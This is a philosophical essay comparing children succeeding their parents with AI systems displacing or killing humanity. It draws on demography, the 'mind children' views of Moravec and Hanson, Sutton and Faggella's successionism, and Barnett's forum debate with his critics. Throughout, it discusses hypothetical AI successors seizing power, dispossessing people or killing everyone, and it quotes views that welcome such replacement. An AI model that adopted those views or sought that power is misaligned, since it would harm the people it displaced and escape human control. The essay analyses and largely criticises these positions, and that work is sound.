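# Being succeeded by children after death and being displaced by AI while alive

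## How children succeed their parents, and what succession by AI would be

As each generation grows old and dies, its children's generation takes over the work, the property and the decisions. Since the 1980s, some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that AI systems could be the next heirs, because people made and taught them and they would carry on after people are gone. The usual reply is that AI, unlike most children, might push its makers aside while they are still alive, or kill them.

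In *ordinary succession*, a generation grows old and dies, and its children's generation carries on. *AI successors* are AI systems that take over from humans most of the work, resources and decisions that shape the future. *Displacement* means being pushed out of one's place by successors while still alive, whether by killing, dispossession or loss of any real say. The *overlap* is the period when the older party and its successors coexist and the successors are becoming, or have become, stronger. It has not begun when a daughter is born, but it is well under way by the time she is forty and her mother has retired.

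### Fifty shared years

Mothers worldwide were on average 28.2 years old at childbirth in 2024, according to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025), which puts a human generation at about 30 years. In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, women's mean age at first birth rose from 26.4 in 2000 to 29.5 in 2022.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts world life expectancy at birth at 73.3 years in 2024. Parent and child get more time together, on average, than the roughly 45 years found by subtracting 28 from 73, because deaths in childhood lower life expectancy at birth and parents have already survived childhood.

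In *How much time is left?*, Striessnig and Trimarchi (2023) estimate how long parents can expect to live after their first child is born. For each of 37 countries, they took women's mean age at first birth and used a life table to find the remaining life expectancy at that age. Mothers can expect between 50 and 58 more years, with Japan and Chile at the top. Fathers can expect fewer because men have children later and die earlier; the gap runs from 6 years in Denmark to almost 12 in Estonia. These figures are for first children in mostly well-off countries, and younger siblings have less time with their parents. They also combine the births and deaths of a single period rather than following real families. Fifty years is a reasonable round figure for a mother and her eldest child, but slightly too high for most other parent-child pairs.

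Survey data from the United States show the same pattern from the child's side. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Parental Mortality is Linked to a Variety of Socio-economic and Demographic Factors* (2019) reports that 26% of Americans aged 45 to 49 had lost their mother and 45% had lost their father. Among those aged 60 to 64, seven in ten had lost their mother. The most common age for losing a parent of either sex was 50 to 54, according to the Bureau's *New 2021 Data Visualization Shows Parent Mortality* (2023).

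### What passes in mid-life and what passes at death

Given these numbers, children take over partly while their parents are still alive. If a woman has her first child at 29 and a half, the OECD average, the child depends on her for about twenty years. Then for some fifteen years both are of working age, which the United Nations counts as 20 to 64. When she turns 65, the child is 35. If she lives as long as Striessnig and Trimarchi's figures suggest, she has another 15 to 22 years in a world that her child's generation increasingly runs.

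The age bracket is a statistical convention. Many people stop work earlier, and heads of firms and governments often stay in their posts long past 65. Nobody records transfers of authority as they do births and deaths, so the date at which power changes hands is much less certain than the other dates here. Still, that date would have to be very wrong for the main handover to come at the parent's death, when the typical child is already past fifty.

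Children do have to wait for their parents to die before they inherit the estate, and the wait is long. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British research body, estimates that people in the UK born in the 1960s lose their last surviving parent at an average age of 58. For the 1970s generation it expects an average of 62, and for the 1980s generation 64. About a third of people born in the 1980s will be in their seventies or older when their last parent dies. Many of them will inherit the family house at around the age they retire.

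Children therefore succeed their parents in two stages, perhaps two decades apart. They take over work and most decisions while their parents are alive, and inherit their parents' property after they die. In between, the parents typically have savings or a pension, a home and a vote, but other people mostly run the world they live in. Anyone who argues that children wait to succeed their parents and AI would not needs to specify which stage they mean.

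### AI as offspring

The best-known statement of the analogy comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), whose reasoning he summarised in *The Universal Robot* (1991). He argues that humans inherit traits through DNA and culture through example, language and books. The cultural inheritance is already larger and changes faster, and fully intelligent robots would allow it to continue without biology. Having learned human skills and values, these machines would be "the children of our minds". The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, maintains in his 2023 Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* that future AIs are "literally our descendants". In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he applies the general theory of Darwinian selection, in which a descendant is any similar thing that an earlier thing brings about and that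 tends to bring about more of the same. He argues that AIs fit this definition because they are inheriting nearly everything in human culture that they can. On his account, evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulgent towards descendants, even very strange ones, and he thinks people who fear AI mistakenly class it as a rival.

Hanson's argument is about a time before such AIs exist. He compares people who worry about them to someone who would forbid people to leave Earth, for fear that space settlers might one day outnumber those who stayed. He grants that once both populations exist, it might make sense to back one's own side. But human descendants live alongside their parents for half a century, and AI successors could be both descendants and rivals in the same decade. A reader commenting on the blog post objects instead that even if the word "descendant" can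 cover machines, it doesn't follow that people's attachment to their children should extend to machines.

The metaphor of mind children is also compatible with very different outcomes for the parents. In the 1991 essay, Moravec has humans living on in a nature preserve that machine industry subsidises from space. In the book, he describes a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny." The difference would matter a good deal to anyone who had to live through one of these outcomes.

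### Who holds such views now

*Successionism* is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Its most eminent sympathiser is probably Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, in 2025. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that September, Sutton argued that succession to AI, or to humans whom AI has augmented, is inevitable, and gave four steps:

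1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole and can arrange how the world is run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton's argument that AI will inevitably succeed us is a prediction, and someone could accept every step of it and still dread the outcome. It gives no date and doesn't cover how people alive at the time would fare. Sutton separately approves of the change. He ranks it among the great stages of the universe, encourages people to think positively about it, and thinks we can choose whether to call AIs our offspring or be horrified by them. He also wants the change to be voluntary, a condition readers can easily miss because he calls it "inevitable".

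His remarks elsewhere are starker. A writer for the Wall Street Journal asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the start of his reply: "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". This is an odd answer, because DNA is what the species passes on, and the question was partly about killing people who would be alive at the time.

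Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises meetings about what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended one in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that happens to carry it, and asked why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it can take it further. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Some hoped to merge with machines, but a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived, since AIs learn from human text and something of the human spirit would live on in them.

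Samuel concludes that successionism is no longer a fringe view. She also points to Larry Page, the Google co-founder, who accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for not wanting digital minds to take over, and to Guillaume Verdon, founder of the "effective accelerationism" movement, which favours building advanced AI as fast as possible. This is evidence that some well-placed people hold or entertain the view, but it doesn't show how many do. People on the guest list didn't necessarily agree with it. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, was there to insist that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

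Spinney (2026) uses Moravec's phrase in a Guardian article, *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* The article opens at a Silicon Valley dinner where the host congratulated his guests, who all worked in AI, on belonging to the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. He expected people to upload their minds to computers instead.

### People, the species and the sum of good

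Whether any such future would be bad depends partly on whom one counts, since "replacing humanity" might mean replacing existing people or replacing the species. *Existing people* are the individuals alive at the time in question, about eight billion today. The *species* is the whole human line, including people not yet born. A catastrophe could kill half of everyone alive and still leave the species able to recover within a few generations. The species could also end without any existing person dying sooner, if everybody stopped having children.

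On the *impartial view*, one judges an outcome by the total good in it, no matter who enjoys that good. If AI successors could be happy, their happiness would count as much as anyone else's, and a galaxy of contented machines might be a better outcome than ten billion contented people. Faggella's torch fits this view, since all the value is in the flame. On the *person-affecting view*, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for particular people who exist or will exist. Someone who holds this view asks who loses and what they lose, and doesn't count a child who is never conceived among the losers.

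Both of these views are about outcomes. A *claim* is instead something a person is owed, such as not being killed or robbed, and others may set it aside only with that person's consent or a very strong justification. A burglar who would enjoy a painting more than its owner does might raise the total by taking it, but would still violate the owner's claim. Someone can hold either view about outcomes and also believe in claims.

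### Five cases

Suppose a woman of 45 has a job, a house and a vote. Five futures are open to her.

In *ordinary succession*, she works for about twenty more years while younger people gradually take over from her. She then lives in retirement, perhaps with some help from her children, and leaves them the house when she dies.

In *supported retirement*, AI successors do the work and make most of the decisions, starting while a person is still in mid-life. She keeps her life, an income and her legal rights, so she can own her house, go to court and vote. Whether this amounts to displacement depends on whether those rights still give her any real say.

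*Dispossession* takes away a person's property, income or say in decisions against her will, but leaves her alive. It could happen through open seizure, or slowly, through rules she opposed but had no power to stop.

In the *childless last generation* case, everyone lives out a full life, has no children, and leaves the world to AI. No existing person dies early or loses anything they own, but the human species ends when the last of them dies.

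*Killing* means that AI successors end her life and the lives of other existing people, either on purpose or as a side effect of pursuing another goal. The term covers the death of all of humanity or a large part of it.

The cases differ in three ways. *Timing* is when in the older party's lives the successors take charge. *Treatment* is what the successors do to and for people during the overlap. *Consent* is whether the people affected agreed.

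| Case | Timing | Treatment during the overlap | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary succession | Work from mid-life on, estate at death | Parents typically keep their property and rights; many receive care | Most parents chose to have children; nobody asks a whole generation |
| Supported retirement | While people are alive, many in mid-life | Life, income and legal rights continue | Left open |
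| Dispossession | While people are alive | Loss of property, income or say | Absent |
| Childless last generation | Complete when the last people die | Full lives, no losses | Left open |
| Killing | Before people would otherwise have died | Loss of life | Absent |

The case has more than one version if it doesn't specify whether people consented. People might vote for supported retirement after a long public debate, or a few companies might bring it about before anyone else notices. The last generation might be childless because each couple preferred it, or because someone had forbidden births.

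## The argument that everyone alive will be replaced anyway

Unless medicine changes a great deal, everyone alive today will be dead in about 120 years. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argues that since every generation is replaced by another anyway, being replaced by AI might not be much worse than being replaced by people not yet born.

He put the argument to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and he aimed it at those who want to slow AI down. Many of them reason from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls astronomical waste. The future could hold so many lives that never having it would be vastly worse than having it a little late, so even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction seems worth a long delay. Barnett accepts this for a giant asteroid, which would leave nobody to build anything afterwards.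 Barnett (2020), in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts that he opened that year and has added to since, objected in February 2024 that AI is different, because other beings would take the place of the humans who died. In early 2025 he added the comparison with ordinary succession. It goes roughly like this:

1. Call the set of all people now alive "shumanity", and the set of all people who could ever live, including future generations, "humanity".
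2. In the normal course of events all of shumanity dies, and the values particular to it die too.
3. Humanity carries on, so something of value outlasts the loss.
4. If AI replaced everyone, shumanity would die, and a civilisation of AIs could also carry on something of value.
5. So, on the impartial view, it isn't obvious that replacement by AI would be much worse than ordinary succession.

Barnett hedges the conclusion twice, with "isn't obvious" and with "much". He counts the deaths of existing people as a major loss in both cases, and says explicitly that it would not be fine if everyone died. But he denies that replacement by AI would be a loss of an entirely different order. He suspects that people who disagree are attached to the human species as a category, over and above its individual members, much as a nationalist might rank the nation above its people. He suggests replacing "human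 values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments to see whether they still sound respectable. In his earlier post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett compares three moral perspectives and concludes that only one clearly favours a long delay for the sake of alignment, the work of giving AIs the goals people want them to have. He finds that perspective uncompelling.

Barnett offers a choice between two futures to show that most people don't put the species first either. In one, everybody now alive gets another hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, after which sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everybody gets two hellish years and a painful death, and a completely new set of biological humans replaces them. Barnett expects most people to choose the future with the aliens, and he is probably right. But the example mostly shows how much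 people care about what happens to existing people. If AI successors killed everyone, the result would combine the brutal ending of the second future with the non-human successors of the first. Barnett himself says the choice doesn't carry over directly to AI.

### The heirs are already alive

Shumanity is the set of people who exist now, including children. It includes a mother of 45 and her daughter of 15, who in ordinary succession will be helping to run things in thirty years. For decades to come, most of the people who take over will be people who are already alive. If AI successors killed everyone, the mother would die and so would the daughter who was supposed to succeed her, perhaps in the same week.

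Barnett can reply that in 120 years the daughter will be dead too, and that we can then compare a world of humans with a world of AIs, none of whom anyone now alive has met. That comparison is legitimate, but it covers only two distant futures and leaves out the years before them, when people alive today would notice the difference.

The claim that a generation's values die with it is also ambiguous, because "values" can mean people's caring or the things they care about. Suppose a woman cares about her village choir. Her caring ends when she dies, but the choir still meets because some younger members care about it too. In ordinary succession, everyone in a generation dies, but much of what they valued continues, often because they spent decades teaching others to value it. Barnett is right that all of their caring is lost. His comparison also requires the loss of what they valued to be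 about equally large whether their heirs are children or AIs, and most of his critics attacked that assumption.

### Whether AIs would take after people

One commenter replied to Barnett that shared genes and culture lead children towards their parents' values much more reliably than anything we are likely to manage with AI. The commenter granted that every generation has some trouble passing on its values, but said Barnett seemed to be treating that partial failure as a reason to accept total defeat. A reply to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that human values might be deeply alike, because people who reflect on what they want may well end up wanting similar things. Its writer calls this a moderate argument, which seems right, since people who reflect a great deal still disagree about many things.

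Barnett responded that he meant the AIs that will actually exist, not AIs picked at random. Those AIs will come out of human training data and methods, so it is unclear to him that they would share less with us than our descendants will. He discusses this further in the Quick takes thread. In April 2024 Barnett wrote that even AIs with goals their makers didn't intend would probably learn from human data and so pick up most of our social and moral concepts. Six months earlier he had compared AIs directly with children, who by young adulthood are usually "value aligned enough to avoid killing all the old people". He added that developers would explicitly train AIs to be benevolent, and would have far more control over that training than parents have over a child's upbringing.

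Barnett's main evidence at the time was GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which he had spent dozens of hours testing and thought more ethical than a large fraction of humans. A commenter called RobertM objected that GPT-4's good behaviour was no evidence about its motives, since it probably had no preferences about the world in any sense most people would recognise. Barnett agreed that it probably didn't have preferences the way humans do, but still thought GPT-4 was the best available guide to later systems.

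An AI trained on human writing will certainly learn what people mean by cruelty, but it may not mind cruelty, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest.

Barnett's choice of case creates a further difficulty. AIs trained on human data may usually turn out decent, but the comparison with ordinary succession matters most where AI successors have killed everyone. If they did so deliberately, they failed the one test he set for children, and we should be less confident that they share our other values. They might still share some. Human conquerors have wiped out whole peoples and been affectionate parents, and AIs might cause mass death as a side effect, or in a war with humans on both sides. But Barnett's optimism about AIs in general is weaker support for optimism about AIs that have killed everyone.

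Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to separate shared values from shared biology. He imagined three societies that might inherit a great deal of power:

- humans very much like us;
- humans like us in nearly every way, except that they have a genetically fixed desire to maximise the number of paper clips and care about everything else only as a means to that;
- aliens very different from us, who nonetheless have something like our concepts of morality, pain, happiness and altruism, and take them about as seriously as we do.

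Greenblatt was almost equally happy with the ordinary humans and the aliens, and quite unhappy with the paper-clip humans. This is a good answer to the charge of favouring one's own species, because he prefers the aliens to some members of his own. It also supports part of Barnett's position, because if the aliens would be acceptable heirs, an AI could in principle be one too. Their remaining disagreement is empirical and concerns what AIs will be like. Greenblatt expects that AIs that seized control of the world would be worse than humans who kept it.

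Barnett thinks people flatter themselves when they compare humans with AIs. He points to factory farming, slavery, war and genocide, and asks critics to judge humans by how they have actually behaved. He also doubts that "human values" are stable enough to preserve, because most people act on fairly selfish preferences, and those preferences change as the old die and the young replace them. When another commenter, Ben Millwood, said that humans at least have the potential to be good, Barnett asked why AIs shouldn't get credit for the same potential. Millwood answered that he expects humans to end factory farming eventually, whereas a typical AI that seized power might pursue a purpose that seems trivial to us and never take up moral philosophy. He didn't claim to be sure, but he thought substantial uncertainty was reason enough to find out whether AIs would be worthy successors before handing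 them power.

The commenter who had raised genes and culture also had an argument that doesn't depend on how AIs turn out. People alive now have inherited things from past generations, often on the understanding that they would pass them on, and so they have obligations to both past and future generations. The commenter concluded that they have no right to trade away future generations' influence to AI systems. The commenter thought these obligations were much weaker towards people in the very distant future, with whom we have hardly any dealings.

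Barnett replied to the point about values but not the one about obligations. In another discussion, he said he feels more loyalty to existing people than to the human species with all its potential descendants. He added that if morality were a matter of joining a useful coalition, future AIs would be better allies than future humans because they would be more powerful, though he doesn't think of morality this way.

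The argument from obligation looks strongest when we can identify the people who are owed something. A 15-year-old girl can complain that her elders gave away her future. Someone's late grandfather may have a complaint too, in the sense that we can break a promise to the dead. It is harder to say who could complain on behalf of people born in 2200 if replacement means that nobody is born then. Someone who holds the person-affecting view will say that people who never exist have lost nothing. One can answer that the duty is owed to the past, or to an enterprise that includes past and future people together, but that is a larger commitment than the commenter spelled out.

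### Whether the reasoning would excuse genocide

On 13 February 2025 David Mathers, another forum commenter, told Barnett that he seemed to be moving between three claims without distinguishing them. The first was that human extinction might be fine if it led to more total welfare. The second was that harm to humanlike, sentient AIs matters as much as harm done by them. The third was that AI will probably do existing people more good than harm. Mathers found the second and third reasonable. He called the first "a sort of Nazi-style view", on which genocide is acceptable so long as the people who replace the dead are better at generating welfare, or worse at it but numerous enough to make up the difference. He thought classical utilitarianism, which tells us to do whatever produces the most welfare overall, might well imply this, and said that if it did, that was a reason to reject it. He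 added that he didn't think Barnett meant to endorse the first claim.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* makes a version of the same objection using an old thought experiment about a "utility monster", a being that turns resources into pleasure so efficiently that every loaf of bread does more good in its hands than in anyone else's. A utilitarian would have to give it all the bread. *Suicidal Compassion* argues that if AIs turn out to be capable of enormous wellbeing, utilitarianism would require us to replace ourselves with them.

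Soon after Mathers wrote, a commenter called harfe said that Barnett's posts gave the impression that he did endorse the claim about extinction, and wondered whether this was the kind of misreading Barnett had complained about. Barnett replied that it would be "a devastating tragedy if every human being died" and that he didn't want AI to replace him, or anyone else, by force. He argued that the deaths of eight billion people would be horrifying, but would not end everything valuable in the universe if AIs went on to build a flourishing civilisation. So, he said, we shouldn't treat every small reduction in the risk as worth any sacrifice. Mathers thanked him and said this made his position much clearer.

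It clears up what Barnett wants, and it would be unfair to keep describing him as relaxed about mass death. But the objection was partly about what his reasoning implies. A utilitarian can consider eight billion deaths a tragedy and still approve of them if the civilisation that follows is good enough.

Barnett avoids this conclusion because, by his own description, he combines a general utilitarian concern with personal attachments to his family, his friends and many other people now alive. In the thread he says that he chooses to value existing people to a substantial, though not overwhelming, degree. This is also why he favours faster AI, which he thinks could save many of their lives. He presents the comparison with ordinary succession as showing what impartial utilitarians ought to believe, and says that someone who rejects utilitarianism could accept it on those terms. A reader could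 therefore agree with his description of utilitarianism and conclude, as Mathers does, that utilitarianism is false.

Lukas Gloor, replying to Barnett in the same thread, gave a reason to resist the trade that doesn't depend on species. Existing people already have life goals, and killing someone who doesn't want to die frustrates those goals. Gloor thought this was worse than frustrating the goals of merely possible beings. He made the point in brackets while arguing for pausing AI, and Barnett's long reply focused on the pause.

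### When an heir kills a parent

Suppose a widow of 70 has left her house to her 41-year-old son in her will. He poisons her, though she would probably have lived only another fifteen years or so, and he would then have inherited the house anyway.

A son on trial for killing his mother could also argue that she would have been replaced anyway. He could say that she was going to die one day, and that her particular tastes and plans would have died with her, as everyone's do. He could add that the family has carried on, and that he has redecorated the house and enjoys it more than she did.

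Everything in this speech may be true, and some of it matters. If he had killed his mother, his sisters and all their children and burned the house down, he would have left the world worse off than he has, and a court might reasonably treat that as a graver crime. Barnett's argument is right only in this limited way. If eight billion people died, it would be better for an AI civilisation to follow them than for the planet to be left dead, provided that civilisation contained something good.

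But the speech doesn't support the conclusion that the son did little wrong, or that it was up to him to decide when his mother's turn was over. "She would have died some day" is true of every murder victim, so if it excused him, it would excuse every murderer. Most murder victims also have heirs, so the existence of an heir is no excuse either, least of all when the heir is the murderer.

The fifteen years the son took from her are part of his offence, but not all of it. Suppose that, unknown to anyone, she had a weak blood vessel in her brain that would have killed her the same night. The poison would then have shortened her life by only a few hours, but the son would still have murdered her. If there had been no poison and the blood vessel had burst when she was 50, she would have lost far more of her life, but nobody would have done anything to her.

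So we have to judge both whether the outcome is bad and whether anyone is wronged. An *outcome* can be bad without anyone being to blame, as when someone dies young of a disease. A *wrong* is something one party does to another in breach of a claim. A worse outcome often makes a wrong more serious, but bad outcomes and wrongs can each occur without the other. In ordinary succession, about eight billion people will die over the next 120 years, and most of those deaths will be bad outcomes that nobody inflicts. We can use that number to help work out what AI successors would have to do to make the world worse than it was going to be, but we can't infer from it that they, or anyone else, may inflict the deaths.

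A convinced utilitarian will say that this second judgement is unnecessary. On that view, the right act is the one with the best outcome, and we forbid murder because societies that forbid it go better. This position is consistent, and a utilitarian can condemn the son because a world in which heirs poison people is frightened and miserable. But this reason disappears once all the potential victims are dead. If AI successors killed everyone quickly and then lived well, there would be no frightened population to weigh against the benefits, and the utilitarian could only compare the welfare lost in the killing with the welfare the successors gained.

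Barnett himself doesn't seem to want a world run on that basis. He hopes AIs will have legal rights, earn wages and own property among humans, and he expects such a society's laws and norms to prohibit killing people. In the thread he says there should be constraints on any actor, human or AI, who threatens violence. If AIs are enough like persons to have rights, as he thinks they may be, they are presumably enough like persons to do wrong. A landslide that buries a village wrongs nobody, but an AI that could understand the villagers' objections and buried them anyway would be more like the son. If it couldn't understand them, the blame would fall on whoever built and released it.

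The son's case still differs from Barnett's question in one way, because Barnett is asking about risk. He wants to know how much people should give up now to reduce the chance that a killer appears, and he isn't defending the killer. We let people drive although we know that some of them will kill pedestrians, and we don't think this makes murder acceptable. Barnett can likewise think that killing everyone would be monstrous and that some risk of it is worth taking. But he would have to justify the risk by what it offers the people exposed to it, such as the medical advances he hopes for. The fact that they will all die eventually doesn't justify it, just as it doesn't justify the risk to pedestrians.

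### Going extinct and being extinct

So far, "the badness of extinction" has covered two different things. In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres, writing about whether it would be bad if a superintelligent AI killed everyone, distinguished the process or event of *going extinct* from the resulting state of *being extinct*. The difference is like that between dying and being dead. A person can dread one and feel calm about the other, or dread both.

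Nearly everybody accepts what Torres calls the *consensus view*, that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. The qualifier "at least" makes this view compatible with three further positions.

People who hold an *equivalence view* think that how bad extinction is depends entirely on how it comes about. The absence of humans afterwards adds nothing, since nobody is left to suffer from it. If people died out without any suffering or early deaths, nothing about it would be bad. Torres holds this position, with some qualifications, and insists that it gives no comfort about violent extinction. Killing eight billion people would be the worst possible catastrophe, simply because no other could have so many victims.

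On a *further-loss view*, being extinct is bad as well. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war would eliminate humanity's whole future. Bostrom's astronomical waste argument is of this kind. *Pro-extinctionists* think that being extinct would be better than carrying on, perhaps because life contains so much suffering or because people do so much damage to other species. Most of them also accept the consensus view, so they oppose killing anyone to bring extinction about. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children. A small group called the Gaia Liberation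 Front is an exception and has called for exterminating humanity with engineered diseases.

Torres illustrates the disagreement with a graph of a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week, plotting how bad it is against the share of people killed. Everyone but a few fanatics draws a line that rises up to 100%. At 100%, the line flattens on an equivalence view, jumps on a further-loss view, and turns down on a pro-extinctionist view.

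Barnett's argument is about the leap. It doesn't change the rising line, as his reply to Mathers confirms, so it doesn't weaken the consensus view. People who hold an equivalence view never believed in the leap, so they don't need the argument. For them, what matters is what happens to people in the process, and ordinary succession and killing by AI differ in exactly that. The argument isn't aimed at pro-extinctionists either, though those who object to suffering in general might want to know whether the AIs would suffer.

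Some people with further-loss views had already conceded Barnett's point in how they defined humanity. Bostrom has used "humanity" to mean intelligent life originating on Earth. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. As Torres observes, on such definitions the right kind of AI could kill every member of our species without causing "human extinction". Torres compares this to genocide rather than to omnicide, the murder of everyone. Two people can therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction even if one of them hopes that AI will replace our species.

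How much of the leap an AI civilisation would cancel depends on what one thinks would be lost in extinction. If the loss is an unfinished project, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, AIs could presumably finish it. The philosopher Günther Anders feared that extinction would inflict a second death on everyone who had already died, because nobody would remember them. AIs trained on human records might remember them in some sense. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has in mind things like graceful dancing, family celebrations and hilarious jokes, which exist only when people do them. AIs might do something similar among themselves, but we can't tell from their abilities whether that would continue what we valued or merely resemble it.

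Knowing that extinction is coming could also make it worse than an ordinary catastrophe. Torres points out that people comfort one another in hard times by saying it isn't the end of the world, which would be false in this case. A dying woman can usually take comfort in thinking of her daughter and the choir. If everyone were dying together, she could think only of the AIs, which would console a few enthusiasts but probably not many others. This is extra suffering for existing people, so it belongs to the rising part of the line, which Barnett's argument doesn't cover.

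For those who care about the total amount of good in the future, it is possible to be more exact. Let *L* be the harm to existing people if AI successors kill them, and let *V* be the value that a human future would have had. Let *r* be the value of the AI civilisation as a proportion of *V*, so that *r* = 1 means the two would be equally good. The total loss is then

*L* + (1 − *r*)*V*.

Barnett's comparison with ordinary succession implies that *r* might be close to 1, which would make the second term close to zero. A critic on the forum complained that he had offered no evidence for this and was using the word "speciesism" to shift the burden of proof. Barnett replied that an AI civilisation might be far better than a human one as well as worse, and that we should suspend judgement. But in an expected-value calculation, treating the two possibilities as balanced means setting the expected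 value of *r* at about 1.

*V* is so large that small errors in *r* matter a great deal. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another ten million years, with a steady population and hundred-year lives, some 500 trillion people would be born. If we simply count lives, which is crude, an *r* of 0.99 means a loss equivalent to five trillion lives, more than 600 times the number of people killed at the start. Replacement by AI is then an astronomical loss after all. If *r* is 1.01, the AIs' extra five trillion far outweigh the eight billion dead, and the utilitarian has to call the killing an improvement, which is what worried Mathers. Barnett's view that the outcome would be dreadful but not on a cosmic scale is consistent with these figures only if *r* lies between about 0.99998 and 1.00002.

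Barnett doesn't try to defend a figure like that. In May 2025 he told Greenblatt that possible futures might differ enormously in value, but that we predict them so badly that the differences shouldn't weigh much in almost all ordinary decisions. He prefers to go by effects that are nearer and harder to fool oneself about. Greenblatt called this understandable but said he didn't share it, and that he becomes more worried about the downside when he has no idea how something will turn out. But if Barnett is right to set the distant future aside, he has set aside the term that his comparison with ordinary succession was about. *L* remains, and it consists of what the AIs would do to people who are alive at the time.

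## When successors take over: after death, late in life or in mid-life

Suppose two healthy women die, one aged 45 and the other 85. Neither experiences being dead, but most people would say the younger woman has lost more. The *deprivation account* of death explains why. According to this account, death is bad for a person because of the good life it takes away, and her loss is the difference between the life she had and the life she would have had if she hadn't died then. Thomas Nagel gave the account its best-known modern defence. On this view, a person can suffer a loss without noticing it, as an heir does when a relative burns a will she never knew about. This is a reply to Epicurus, who argued that death can't harm us because we no longer exist when it arrives.

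The account has problems with deaths both very early and very late in life. Taken literally, it implies that a newborn's death is the worst, because a newborn loses the most years, but many people think it is worse to die at 20. The philosopher Jeff McMahan replies that losing future years is less bad for someone with only weak psychological ties to the future self who would have enjoyed them, and a newborn has hardly any such ties.

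In *Longevity*, the philosopher Douglas MacLean (2024) doubts that extra years add value to a life that is already full. He compares such a life to a good fortnight's holiday in Spain that is already complete. A third week might be pleasant, but it wouldn't make the holiday better. He allows exceptions, such as Manet, who painted some of his finest flower pictures in his last weeks. He also accepts that healthy 80-year-olds have good reason to want to go on living, but claims that doing so rarely makes their lives better as a whole.

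Even if MacLean is right, neither that view nor the deprivation account determines who may end such a life. The deprivation account measures what someone loses, and a killing can be murder even when the victim loses very little, as the case of the poisoned widow showed.

### Ten, forty or eighty years from now

The account lets us put rough numbers on the date at which AI successors might kill everyone. According to the United Nations, about a quarter of the world's people are under 15 and a tenth are 65 or over. If death rates stay as they are, then of every 100 people who reach 20, about 85 will reach 60, 46 will reach 80 and 5 will reach 95. These figures are rounded and roughly fit a world life expectancy of 73, so results based on them could be off by a few percentage points.

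| If AI killed everyone in | People alive today who would still be living | Average years each would lose | Total loss to people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 91%, or 7.3 billion | 38 | 275 billion years |
| 40 years | 55%, or 4.4 billion | 22 | almost 100 billion years |
| 80 years | 6%, or under 500 million | 5 or 6 | under 3 billion years |

A mother who is 45 today would be 55 at the first date and would lose about 24 years, while her daughter, now 15, would lose about 50. By the second date, the mother would probably have died. The daughter would then be 55 and would also lose about 24 years.

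The totals fall so steeply because the table leaves out everyone born from now on. The United Nations expects around ten billion people later this century. If AI killed everyone in 80 years, it would kill more people than if it did so tomorrow, and nearly all of them haven't been born yet. In *Intimations of Immortality*, the British philosopher John Harris (2002) compares two poisons in a water supply, one that kills at once and one that kills people a hundred years later. He thinks we have just as much reason to keep out the slow poison. But he says that choosing not to have descendants harms nobody. A later date therefore protects people alive today, but it reduces the number of victims only if fewer people are alive then.

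If AI displaced people without killing them, the same figures would show how long they would live after being displaced. If the takeover happened in ten years, that would be 38 years on average, most of an adult life. How bad those years were would depend on how the successors treated people.

### Making way for the young

There is an older dispute about whether people should leave room for those who come after them, much of it about medicine that might slow or stop ageing. Leon Kass, an American physician and bioethicist, argued for leaving room in *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, a First Things article adapted from a lecture he gave in Jerusalem in 2000.

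Kass thinks mortality is good for the people who are mortal. He doubts that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more tennis. He argues that most people need a deadline to take their lives seriously, that love and beauty move us partly because they don't last, and that only someone who can die can give up their life for something better. He also argues that parents bring children up to take their place, so parents who want their children to flourish must in time "wither and give ground". Even vigorous old people, he says, tend to stop seeing the world afresh, lose their anger at injustice and become less ambitious, while the young bring back hope and boldness.

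Kass also says he sees nothing good in anyone dying before their time. He praises a limit built into human life but does not invite anyone to enforce it. An AI takeover would also fit his argument badly, because his answer to mortality is children and their education, and if AI replaced the children too, the old would have nobody to make way for.

Harris agrees that a society needs new people and fresh ideas. If treatments for ageing slowed the turnover too much, he says, the fairest course might be "generational cleansing". A society would decide together how long it is reasonable to live, help as many people as possible to reach that age in good health, and then make sure they died. In a note to *Immortal ethics*, a later version of the argument, Harris (2004) says he chose the phrase for its unpleasant associations.

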